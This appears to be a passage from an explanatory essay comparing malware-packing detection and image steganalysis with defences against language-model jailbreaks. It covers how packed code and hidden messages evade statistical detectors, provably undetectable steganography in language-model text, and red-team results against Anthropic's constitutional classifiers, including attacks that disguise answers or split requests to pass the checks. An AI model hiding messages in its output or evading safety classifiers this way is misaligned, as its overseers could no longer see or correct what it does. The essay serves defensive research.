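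A tool can compute entropy over a whole file, over each section of a Windows program, or over a sliding window. Whole-file entropy is diluted in the same way as whole-prompt perplexity, because a small packed section hardly changes the byte counts of a large file. In the test by Zhong and colleagues, a whole-file threshold of 7.0 detected 46.5 percent of packed files, while another tool's section-by-section rule with the same threshold detected 68.6 percent. For files packed with a tool called MEW, the whole-file rule detected 1.4 percent and the section rule detected 99.8 percent.

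Closer scanning also produces more false alarms. Li and colleagues measured them on 6,038 programs that come with Windows and 22,108 from SourceForge, a site for open-source software. None of the programs were packed.

| Threshold and scope | Windows programs wrongly flagged | SourceForge programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0, whole file | 2.0% | 16.6% |
| 7.0, sections | 18.4% | 28.3% |
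| 7.0, windows of 2,048 bytes | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| 6.5, whole file | 19.9% | 29.6% |
| 6.5, sections | 38.9% | 45.4% |
| 6.5, windows of 2,048 bytes | 46.7% | 59.4% |

Ordinary program data causes these false alarms. The Windows character map has sections of complex data whose entropy exceeds 6.5 bits, and the WordPad text editor contains a table of addresses that looks random when it fills most of a window. As with windowed perplexity, one unusual stretch is enough to trigger an alarm.

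### Packed malware with ordinary entropy

Researchers had known since at least 2012 that some malware was designed to keep its entropy low, but many treated it as too rare to matter. To measure how common it was, Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs submitted between 2013 and 2019 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. They included only files that more than 20 engines flagged as malicious. The entropy of the whole file, each of its sections and any data appended to its end also had to be below 7.0 bits, so the usual rule would classify every program as unpacked.

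The researchers ran the programs to find out which were actually packed. A packed program has to write its restored code into memory before executing it, so their tool recorded every memory address a program wrote to and checked whether the program later executed instructions from that address. Each program ran on a virtual machine for up to 40 minutes, with a simulated internet connection so that it would behave normally.

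Harmless programs also load shared libraries into memory and then run them, so the tool ignored library code. It also ignored programs that wrote and executed fewer than 800 bytes, since these had probably decrypted only a small fragment. The researchers discarded 3,705 programs that had done too little to be judged, for example because they crashed or detected the virtual machine, which left 46,295 programs.

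Of the malware samples with low whole-file entropy, 14,583 (31.5 percent) were packed and had low entropy throughout. Another 5,386 (11.6 percent) contained high-entropy data, but in gaps outside the file's sections and in amounts too small to affect the whole-file score. Excluding that group, 35.6 percent of the samples were packed. Among 476 other low-entropy samples, from espionage and other targeted campaigns, 15 percent were packed.

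These percentages describe malware that had already passed an entropy check, so they don't show what share of all packed malware has low entropy. That share could be much smaller. The percentages also depend on which malware families were spreading at the time, because three families supplied about half of the packed samples. Even so, researchers have often used a threshold of 7.0 to build collections of unpacked malware, and a third of such a collection could be packed.

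A second tool traced how each program restored its code and sorted the methods into five classes:

| Class of scheme | Share of packed samples | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Polyalphabetic substitution | 49.7% | Slight increase |
| Monoalphabetic substitution | 35.5% | None |
| Padding | 8.0% | Decrease |
| Encoding | 4.4% | Decrease |
| Transposition | 0.3% | None |
| Unknown | 2.1% | |

Most of these schemes do not lower entropy. Ordinary machine code averages about 6.2 bits, well below the threshold, so a scheme passes if it leaves the byte counts roughly unchanged. An entropy filter detects strong encryption and good compression, but malware authors need neither to keep a scanner from recognizing the code.

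### Signatures and classifiers

Entropy is only one of the static features that a scanner can compute, meaning features that don't require running the program. Many scanners also look for signatures, which are byte patterns or section names left by known packers. On the low-entropy malware, signatures flagged unpacked programs more often than packed ones. PEiD, a popular signature tool, flagged 2.6 percent of the packed programs and 13.1 percent of the unpacked ones, while Manalyze's signatures flagged 1.7 and 9.6 percent. Some unpacked programs had section names that well-known packers use, and Mantovani and colleagues suspect that the malware writers may have added these names as decoys.

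Manalyze also has general rules, such as flagging unusual section names and sections that are both writable and executable. These did better, flagging 57.3 percent of packed programs and 22.9 percent of unpacked ones.

The researchers then combined all the static features from 15 earlier methods. Besides entropy, these covered the file's header, known oddities of packed files, sequences of instructions, sequences of bytes, and other tests of randomness. They trained three kinds of classifier on three-quarters of the programs and tested them on the rest, with and without the entropy features.

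| Classifier | Unpacked programs wrongly flagged | Packed programs missed | Missed without entropy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 25.0% | 24.6% |
| Neural network | 6.3% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Random forest | 0.2% | 32.8% | 31.5% |

Removing entropy made the classifiers slightly better at finding packed programs. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen only files whose entropy looked ordinary.

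Mantovani and colleagues conclude that even the best classifier found only about 70 percent of packed programs. This is true of the random forest, but the neural network found 84 to 88 percent, depending on the amount of training data. Even the neural network is too inaccurate to settle whether a given file is packed. Among 1,000 low-entropy malware files like theirs, about 356 would be packed. The network would miss about 45 of those and wrongly flag about 41 unpacked files. It might do worse on new malware families, because many test files probably had close relatives in the training data.

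Earlier studies had reported much lower error rates. One used only entropy and missed 2.5 percent of packed files, with no false alarms. But researchers often built their test sets by applying well-known packers to harmless programs. Nobody had designed the packed files in these tests to look ordinary, and the same was true of the GCG strings in the first tests of perplexity filters.

The classifiers failed partly because some packed files looked normal. They had standard section names, an entry point in the usual place, and a normal number of functions imported from Windows. By the data-processing argument, no classifier can separate packed from unpacked files if its features have the same distribution for both, so a better classifier would need different features.

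### Reading packed data as if it were code

Li and colleagues measured whether the bytes make sense as instructions. A disassembler converts bytes into processor instructions, and it will convert almost anything, including text, images and encrypted data. Real code becomes a sensible sequence, such as a comparison followed by a jump that depends on its result. When the input is packed data, the disassembler produces what the researchers call pseudo-instructions, which may be valid individually but do nothing coherent together. They compare these to invented words such as "boak", which look like English but mean nothing.

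The Pack-ALM detector is a language model for instructions. It first disassembles the file from start to end. Exact numbers in the instructions would give the model too many different tokens to learn, so the detector replaces them with labels. For example, one label marks a jump to an address inside the program, and another marks a jump to an address outside it. Real code would rarely contain the second kind of jump.

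The researchers first hid or replaced parts of about 236 million instructions from 4,207 unpacked programs and trained the model to predict the originals, which taught it how parts of instructions normally fit together. They then trained it on labeled examples to classify each stretch of a file as real instructions, ordinary data or packed data. A simpler classifier uses the pattern of the model's labels across a file to decide whether the whole program is packed.

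This approach uses the order of the bytes, which entropy discards. The difference is clearest with transposition, which leaves the byte counts unchanged. Pack-ALM recognized 92 percent of the stretches packed this way, compared with 60 to 65 percent for three other language models for code. On encoding and the two kinds of substitution, Pack-ALM's accuracy was 95 to 96 percent. An entropy threshold of 7.0 detected none of the stretches in these four classes. The researchers left padding out of this test because long runs of repeated data are easy to find.

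They also tested whole programs, including 13,553 of the packed samples from Mantovani and colleagues.

| Detector | Unpacked programs wrongly flagged | Ordinary packed programs detected | Low-entropy packed malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack-ALM | 0.30% | 99.05% | 95.32% |
| Detect It Easy | 0% | 87.63% | 0.96% |
| Entropy above 7.0 | 17.26% | 76.35% | 0.03% |

The 0.03 percent for entropy arises because Mantovani and colleagues chose only samples that scored below 7.0. They did not limit the entropy of short windows, so window scanning is a fairer comparison. In a separate test, Li and colleagues scanned 2,048-byte windows and detected 69 percent of the low-entropy malware at the same threshold and 90 percent at 6.5. Byte entropy found most of this malware only at settings that also flagged between a quarter and three-fifths of unpacked programs. Pack-ALM's main advantage is that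 it detects this malware with few false alarms.

None of the packers used to train Pack-ALM appeared in its tests, so it can handle packers it hasn't seen, but its training data did include low-entropy schemes. The test malware dates from 2019 or earlier, years before Pack-ALM existed, and its writers were trying to evade the scanners of that time. An attacker who knew about the model could try to make packed data resemble sensible instructions. That is probably much harder than keeping byte counts ordinary, but the results don't show how much harder.

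### Packed does not mean malicious

A perfect packing detector would still be a poor malware detector, because many harmless programs are packed too. Software companies pack their programs to deter copying and protect trade secrets. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files from a security company's customers and found packing in 75 percent of the malware and, in some periods, in as many as half of the harmless files. It also cites an analysis of three million downloads, in which 58 percent of malicious files and 54 percent of harmless ones used known packers.

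In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller difference among 200,000 Windows programs, where 76.2 percent of malware and 73.1 percent of harmless files were packed. They define packing broadly, so it also covers software installers.

Packing is weak evidence that a file is malicious. With the figures of 75 and 50 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so learning that a file is packed multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 1.5. With Qaiser and colleagues' figures, the ratio is only 1.04.

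Antivirus products have nevertheless treated packing as strong evidence. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial protector Themida, and submitted them to VirusTotal. There, 564 of the programs were each flagged as malicious by more than ten engines.

Classifiers can learn from their training data to mistake packing for a sign of malware. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained one on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, it wrongly flagged 23.4 percent of new packed harmless programs, compared with 2.6 percent of unpacked ones. They also trained a classifier on harmless programs packed with four packers and malware packed with five others, then swapped the packers for the test. Its accuracy never exceeded 12.6 percent, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to recognize the packers.

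Training on harmless and malicious files packed with the same tools worked better, since many packers leave traces of the original program, such as parts of its header. But the classifier sometimes failed on packers missing from its training data. It wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless programs packed with one such tool, Petite, but 83 percent of those packed with another, kkrunchy.

The researchers then wrote their own packer, which encrypted the entire original program with a strong cipher. A classifier trained on its output was still right 73 percent of the time, but only because of file size and whole-file entropy. The harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger, and a larger encrypted part raised the entropy of the whole file. Once the researchers removed these two features and chose the others from a balanced set of files, accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing,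 because nothing left in the encrypted file could show what the program did.

### Running the program

Analysts can still learn what such a program does by running it. The processor can't execute encrypted instructions, so the program has to decrypt them first, however ordinary its file looks. In dynamic unpacking, a tool runs the program in an isolated environment, waits for the decrypted code to appear in memory, and copies it. A jailbreak written in ordinary language is already in its final form when the filter reads it, so there is no later step that reveals hidden text.

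VirusTotal receives an average of over 680,000 new files a day, according to Aghakhani and colleagues. Running each one for the full 40 minutes that Mantovani and colleagues allowed would occupy about 19,000 machines around the clock. Their tool for identifying the packing scheme took even longer, averaging 90 minutes per file.

Some malware also checks for signs of a virtual machine or an analysis tool and stops before it unpacks anything. Other malware restores only a small piece of its code at a time, so the complete program is never in memory for a tool to copy. Aghakhani and colleagues found no packing in 5,752 malicious files using two systems that run programs and several signature tools. When they inspected 20 of these files by hand, 18 contained unpacking routines.

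The labels from Mantovani and colleagues have similar gaps. Li and colleagues ran Pack-ALM on the 26,326 programs the earlier study had labeled unpacked and found packed data in about 24 percent of them. They report that 1,484 of the programs unpacked code when run in a sandbox. Counting these as packed would raise the earlier study's 35.6 percent to about 39 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of packing. One program, for example, contained a second, packed program and wrote it out as a separate file, so the first program never executed code it had written into its own memory.

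Because running a file takes machine time, analysts usually scan files first and run only those that look packed. A false alarm wastes some of that time, but a packed file that the scan misses goes on to the next stage with its code still hidden. Zhong and colleagues sorted about 27,000 malware samples into 46 categories and found that correcting the packer labels and unpacking the files accordingly raised the average precision of malware classification by 13.6 percentage points.

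## Steganalysis and image statistics

Unlike packing, which hides what a program does, steganography hides the existence of a message, usually by placing it inside an innocent-looking file such as a photo. Researchers call the original file the cover and the hidden message the payload. Steganalysis means detecting that a file carries a payload. The analyst doesn't have to read the message, and usually can't, because senders normally encrypt it first.

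In July 2018, a General Electric employee emailed himself a picture of a sunset that contained 40 hidden Excel and MATLAB files. The picture looked innocent and did not trigger the company's intrusion detection system, according to *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019).

Researchers usually explain the problem with a story that Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden inspects every message they exchange. The warden knows which hiding method they might use and lacks only their secret key. Designers of hiding methods also study published detectors, so the field has dealt with adaptive opponents from early on.

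### Counting pairs of values

A digital picture stores brightness as whole numbers. Simple hiding programs overwrite the last binary digit of each number with a message bit. This changes the brightness by at most one step, too little to see, but it alters the histogram, the count of how often each value occurs.

The last digit distinguishes 100 from 101 and 102 from 103. Overwriting it can turn 100 into 101 or the reverse, but never into 99 or 102. An encrypted message has about as many zeros as ones, so a completely filled picture has about as many 100s as 101s, however unequal they were before. Pak (2013), in *IDC Lecture 15*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the expected count after embedding. If the cover has $c_{2i}$ pixels with the even value and $c_{2i+1}$ with the odd one, and a share $q$ of all pixels carries message bits, then

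$$E[s_{2i}]=\left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right)c_{2i}+\frac{q}{2}\,c_{2i+1}$$

Suppose a cover image has 600 pixels with the value 100 and 200 with the value 101. If half the pixels carry message bits, the expected counts are 500 and 300. If all of them do, the expected counts are 400 and 400. The total for the pair stays at 800, so an analyst can calculate the expected count of 400 from the altered image alone.

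The chi-square test of Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, which they presented in 1999, measures how far the even values are from their pair averages $e_i$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(s_{2i}-e_i)^2}{e_i},\qquad e_i=\frac{s_{2i}+s_{2i+1}}{2}$$

The table applies the test to an invented picture with four pairs of values, before and after a message fills it.

| Pair | Counts before | Counts after | Pair average | Contribution before | Contribution after |
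|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101 | 600, 200 | 412, 388 | 400 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 102, 103 | 150, 250 | 194, 206 | 200 | 12.5 | 0.18 |
| 104, 105 | 320, 480 | 385, 415 | 400 | 16 | 0.56 |
| 106, 107 | 90, 110 | 107, 93 | 100 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Total | | | | 129.5 | 1.59 |

The test then compares the total with a chi-square distribution to estimate how likely such differences would be if the pairs were even. This probability is practically zero for the cover and about 0.66 for the altered picture. The high value is suspicious because pairs in ordinary pictures are rarely this even.

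Westfeld and Pfitzmann's test starts at the beginning of the picture and examines a growing sample. It works well if the message fills the picture from the start, but unaltered pixels dilute the evidence if the program scatters its changes. Provos (2001), in *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis*, instead used a fixed-size sample that slides across the picture, much like a windowed perplexity filter. This version detected scattered changes that the original test had missed.

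### Keeping the histogram intact

Provos had extended the test in order to defeat it. His program, OutGuess, hid messages in JPEG files, which store each block of 8 by 8 pixels as 64 coefficients, each recording how strongly a particular wave pattern appears in the block. Overwriting the last digits of coefficients evens out pairs of them, as it does with brightness values.

Provos's first correction preserved the share of ones among the least significant bits and the entropy of those bits, but it made the histogram look even more suspicious. His second version made compensating changes elsewhere in the image, so that the count of each coefficient value stayed almost the same. Provos pointed out that if every count stays exactly the same, no statistic based only on these counts can detect a difference.

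He tested this on 54 of his own photos, which averaged about 46,000 usable coefficients each. The message was the first chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, compressed to about 14,700 bits. The sliding test flagged an uncorrected picture and one with the first correction, but not one with the second. The protection reduced capacity because OutGuess had to leave at least half of the usable coefficients free of message bits. It also altered more coefficients, which made the message easier to detect with tests that measured something other than counts.

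Other programs evaded the chi-square test but left different traces. F5 moved coefficients toward zero instead of overwriting their last digits, so it didn't even out the pairs. But Vlasov explains that this produced too many zeros, which made the pictures easier to detect. A later version, nsF5, eliminated that effect.

An attacker who preserves a statistic to defeat one published test can create a pattern that another test finds more easily. Böhme and Westfeld's *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* examined a method that protected the histogram by leaving certain groups of pixels alone. Their detector used the preserved statistics as evidence, and it worked more reliably than the chi-square test did when the same message was scattered across the picture by overwriting last digits.

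### From counts to relationships

A histogram shows how often each value occurs, but not where. For example, a smooth row of eight pixels might have the values 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, and an altered row the values 4, 5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 4, 5. Both contain four 4s and four 5s, so every test based on counts gives the same result for both. But neighboring pixels differ in one place in the smooth row and in five places in the altered one.

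Later detectors measured relationships of this kind. By 2008, a leading detector for JPEG pictures used 274 numerical features of each picture. Some came from histograms, while others described how coefficients within a block depended on one another or how neighboring coefficients differed. A classifier trained on pictures with and without hidden messages learned which combinations of features indicated a message. Restoring the histogram was no longer enough, because the sender also had to keep these relationships ordinary.

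Designers responded by giving each possible change a score for how easily it might be noticed, and choosing changes with a low total score. A change in a clear blue sky scores high because its surroundings are so regular, while a change in gravel or leaves scores low. In Vlasov's example of a street scene, a large payload mostly altered the street and the parking lot. She notes that designers set the scores by rule of thumb because nobody can measure how detectable a single change is.

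*Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography* based its measure of distortion on the features that detectors already used. Its method, HUGO, extended these to more than ten million features and tried to preserve them when hiding a message. On one collection of pictures, HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of security. LSB matching, an older method, did not take into account how detectable each change would be.

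Large sets of features are harder for a detector to use than for a sender. A detector has to learn which features matter from a limited number of example pictures, and millions of features would make this difficult. A sender only has to compare two versions of one picture, which probably explains why HUGO could use so many features.

Kodovský and Fridrich (2011), in *Steganalysis in high dimensions*, argued that detectors also had to capture more statistics. One 2009 feature set had 686 features, a 2010 set had 1,234, and the set Vlasov used in 2019 had 22,510. Such "rich" sets combine many smaller models of how coefficients relate within and between blocks. They made it harder for a sender to preserve everything the detector measured.

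Neural networks then replaced much of the manual work of choosing features. *Deep Residual Network for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (2019) describes their superiority to classifiers with rich features as firmly established. Its network, SRNet, improved detection significantly, especially for JPEG pictures. It did better still with a second input, the "selection channel", which estimates where the hiding method was likely to make changes. An analyst can use such estimates when a sender consistently prefers textured areas, such as gravel, to smooth ones, such as sky.

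*Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, by an independent programmer, reached 89.43 percent accuracy on S-UNIWARD, a data-hiding method that minimizes distortion, and lists the original paper's accuracy as 89.77 percent. The test used a large payload of 0.4 bits per pixel, or 50 kilobytes in a million-pixel picture. In ordinary traffic, where payloads are rare, most pictures flagged at this accuracy would still be false alarms.

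### A limit that covers every detector

Each new detector in this sequence found something that earlier ones had missed, so passing today's tests doesn't prove that a method is safe. Cachin proposed a measure of security that doesn't depend on any particular test. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of covers and $P_S$ the distribution of files with payloads. Their relative entropy is

$$D(P_C\|P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

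It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the method is perfectly secure and no detector can do better than guessing. As Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains, processing a file can't increase this quantity, so it limits the error rates of every detector. For a false positive rate $\alpha$ and a detection rate $\delta$,

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{\delta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\delta}\le D(P_C\|P_S)$$

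The table shows what this implies for a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| Relative entropy in bits | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 53% |

Total variation distance also limits every detector, but relative entropy adds up across independent parts of a file. Suppose the last binary digit of a pixel is 1 in 60 percent of cases in the cover and 50 percent after embedding. The relative entropy is about 0.029 bits for one pixel and 2.9 bits for a hundred independent ones. At 2.9 bits, a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least 13 percent of payloads. For a thousand pixels, the relative entropy is 29 bits, and the guaranteed share of misses is too small to protect the sender.

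Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Ker distinguishes artificial covers, which follow a formula, from empirical covers, which come from the real world. He says statistical models of empirical covers are very inaccurate, and asks how one could ever know that a real system is perfect. A designer can show that relative entropy is zero under a particular model of photographs, but a detector may use some regularity that the model leaves out.

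### Why a larger picture holds proportionally less

According to the square root law, if embedding is imperfect, the payload a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the picture's size. A picture with a hundred times as many pixels can safely carry only about ten times as much.

The reason is clearest in a simple case that Ker uses for a proof. The cover consists of $n$ independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability $p$. On average, $m$ of them carry payload, and these are 1 with a different probability $q$. The analyst just counts the ones. Embedding shifts the expected count by $m|q-p|$, while the count in ordinary covers naturally varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The gap between covers and altered files, in standard deviations, is therefore about

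$$d=\frac{m\,|q-p|}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

$d$ stays constant only if $m$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. If $m$ grows faster, $d$ increases without limit and detection becomes almost certain.

Suppose again that $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.5, and that the detector's false positive rate is 1 percent. The table gives detection rates for three ways of choosing the payload. Each starts with 10,000 payload bits in a cover of one million.

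| Size of cover, in bits | Payload stays at 1% of the cover | Payload grows with the square root | Payload stays at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 4 million | 96% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | 39% | 2% |

The sender can hide 100,000 bits in the largest cover and keep the detection rate at 39 percent. That payload is a tenth of the million bits needed to fill 1 percent of the cover.

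Relative entropy extends this limit from one detector to all detectors. When few bits change, the relative entropy per bit is roughly proportional to the square of the altered share, $(m/n)^2$, so the total across $n$ bits is roughly proportional to $m^2/n$. If $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, this total shrinks toward zero, and every detector eventually does little better than chance.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

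- The embedding must be imperfect, so that payload bits have a different distribution from the bits they replace. A perfectly secure method escapes the law, and its capacity grows in direct proportion to the cover.
- The simple version treats the cover's bits as independent, which pixels are not. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, but still assumes that the embedding changes are independent of one another.
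- The secret key that determines where the payload goes must grow at least in proportion to the payload. Otherwise an analyst with unlimited computing time could search the possible locations.

The law also applies to a payload spread across many pictures. A sender with a hundred similar photos can safely hide only about ten times as much as in one, because a warden can pool weak evidence from all of them. Ker adds that in 2010 nobody yet knew a good practical way to pool it.

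Experiments support the law even though real pictures violate some of its assumptions. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* tested it in 2008 on three hiding methods. Vlasov repeated the test in 2019, using the 22,510-feature detector against J-UNIWARD, a newer hiding method that minimizes distortion. She cropped covers of different sizes from 9,539 photos taken with a single camera and 10,000 from a collection taken with seven cameras.

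Her results matched the predictions. Detection got harder in larger pictures when the payload stayed the same and easier when the payload grew in proportion to the picture. When the payload grew with the square root of the picture's size, detection difficulty stayed about the same. She also found some support for a slightly more generous rule, in which the safe payload grows with $\sqrt{n}\log n$. Under that rule, going from one million to four million pixels would allow about 2.2 times the payload instead of twice.

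These experiments can't establish the true limit, which would require a perfect sender and an optimal detector. Cropping changes a picture's content as well as its size. A crop around the center may contain more detail than the original, and detail affects detection.

### Messages in the output of generative models

Perfect steganography is hard in photographs because nobody knows their distribution. The sender can know the distribution of a language model's text exactly, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

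Programs usually choose a model's next token at random according to these probabilities. An encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, so in principle a sender can use its bits to choose the tokens instead. If the model gives four tokens a probability of one quarter each, two encrypted bits select one of them. Each token still appears a quarter of the time, so the message doesn't change the distribution.

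The payload can't exceed the total entropy of the token choices. If next-token entropy averages two bits, a 500-token text can carry at most about 1,000 bits. Because embedding leaves the distribution unchanged, the square root law doesn't apply, and the safe payload grows in proportion to the text's length.

Researchers had the basic idea long before they had suitable models. Ker describes a method from 2002 in which the sender keeps drawing covers until one matches the message. Matching 8 bits takes an average of 256 draws, and matching 20 takes about a million, so the payload has to be very small. *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models* (2018) used generative models to supply both these draws and exact probabilities. It tested its systems with two image models and WaveNet, which generates sound, and reports that the leading detectors of the time could not tell covers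 with hidden messages from those without.

Later work made this more practical for text. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) reviews several methods, including one based on minimum entropy coupling. The coupling links the encrypted message to the model's output without changing the distribution of either. When the coupling has low entropy, each strongly predicts the other, so the recipient can recover more of the message from the text. The sender and recipient need the same model and tokenizer, and usually a cryptographic source of random-looking numbers.

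Many other methods lack this guarantee. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) states that heuristic methods often alter the model's distribution, which makes them less secure. An analyst with the same model could look for the difference. For example, a long text that the model generated normally should have an average surprise close to the model's average entropy, but a method that favored likely tokens would make the average surprise lower.

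The same paper points out that people can't use the provable methods it builds on unless they can obtain the model's explicit probabilities. It proposes a provably secure alternative that doesn't need these probabilities. If this method works as described, withholding next-token probabilities from customers won't prevent this kind of steganography.

In these proofs, "undetectable" means indistinguishable from the same model's ordinary output, not from human writing. A warden who expects letters written by people could confiscate everything that reads like chatbot output, whether or not it carries a message. The spread of machine-written text helps the sender because such output then attracts less suspicion.

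The guarantees also rely on encryption, so most assume that the warden can't break the cipher. They cover only the text, and as with spam, the most useful evidence may lie outside it. Cyber Magazine's *“Perfectly secure” algorithm could aid spread of free speech* reports that one such algorithm could help journalists and aid workers in countries that ban encryption, but warns that someone might find a steganography app on the user's phone.

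### A payload doesn't have to do anything

Steganography shows how completely a sender can defeat surface statistics, but doing the same with a jailbreak is harder. A hidden message only has to look ordinary and stay readable to a recipient with the key, while a jailbreak has to look ordinary and still make a model do something that ordinary inputs don't.

Working attacks cannot have perfect security in Cachin's sense, because they must make the model give an answer it should refuse. If one ordinary prompt in a million would also have this effect, a detector that flagged exactly the prompts with the effect would catch every working attack and flag only one ordinary prompt in a million. The distributions of ordinary prompts and working attacks are therefore almost as far apart as two distributions can be. A steganographer can bring that distance to zero because a covertext with a payload has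 no such effect.

But the detector in this example tests what a prompt does, which a perplexity filter can't do. Such a detector may be too slow to use.

The square root law doesn't carry over directly, because a GCG string normally sits in one place, where a windowed filter can find it. Steganographers can scatter their changes because the recipient has a key that gives their locations. The target model has no key, so scattering the string's tokens through a long text would probably stop the attack from working.

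Senders of hidden messages can also respond to a stricter detector by sending less. HUGO could leave millions of features almost undisturbed partly because any sufficiently small set of changes served its purpose. An attacker can't scale down a jailbreak request in the same way, although spreading it over several messages comes close. The defender can also examine the model's answer, whereas the recipient of a hidden message may do nothing observable after reading it.

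## Classifiers that judge meaning, and statistics as one layer

A jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, so a defender can use trained safety classifiers to examine what the user is asking for and what the answer contains. Like Graham's spam filter, these classifiers learn from examples of both harmful and harmless text. But they are usually language models, so they can respond to the meaning of a whole passage, whereas Graham's filter only counted words.

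Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed tests of such classifiers. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Anthropic's post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives an example that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A perplexity filter might score requests for the two almost the same.

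Sharma and colleagues then use a language model without safety training to write requests and answers for every category on the list. They translate these texts, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, but keep each text's harmful or harmless label. This trains the classifier to ignore differences in form, which is all a perplexity filter measures. They found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection.

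A trained classifier doesn't necessarily judge meaning. The malware classifiers that Aghakhani and colleagues tested had learned to recognize packers, and a safety classifier could similarly learn to flag any mention of chemistry. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open prompt classifier whose constitution includes harmless boundary cases intended to prevent this. The stated goal is to recognize unsafe intent rather than vocabulary that looks unsafe.

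### Checking requests and answers

An input check examines the prompt and can stop a harmful request before the model answers. But the attacker controls the prompt's wording and can choose from countless stories and pretexts.

An output check examines the answer, where the attacker has less freedom. However natural the prompt sounds, the answer is useful to the attacker only if it contains the harmful information. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates at every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold.

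Attackers can respond by getting the model to disguise its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some disguised answers look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Other attacks evade an input check by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Both weaknesses come from checking the prompt and the answer separately, so the researchers replaced the input check with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

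Disguises also make the model less capable. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3 and 49 percent under two attacks of this kind. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get a worse answer. The large difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

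Output checks are less useful when the harm isn't in the text. If instructions hidden in an email make an assistant forward a passport number, the forwarded message may look ordinary.

### Tests of the first system

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 participated actively. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

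None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. Many of the best-scoring attacks exploited the grading, for example by producing very long answers that happened to include more of the expected details.

The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. The researchers also used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each part of the system contributed:

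| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input check | 2% |
| Safety training, input check and output check | 0.5% |

The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because participants trying to avoid detection had altered the questions so much that the answers no longer scored well. The table doesn't show how the output check would have performed without the input check.

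An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was tested on about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The success rate fell from 86 percent with safety training alone to 4.4 percent with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the amount of computation by 23.7 percent. For comparison, the perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of ordinary instructions.

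In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody passed all eight levels, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo made attacks easier than usual, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

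### A cheap first stage

Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the earlier pair of checks. To reduce this, they added a lightweight first stage that examines all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes as it processes each token. If $h_t$ is the list of these numbers at token $t$, the probe multiplies them by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and averages the result over $M$ tokens:

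$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w^{\top}h_{t-k}+b\right),\qquad \text{estimated probability of harm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar z_t}}$$

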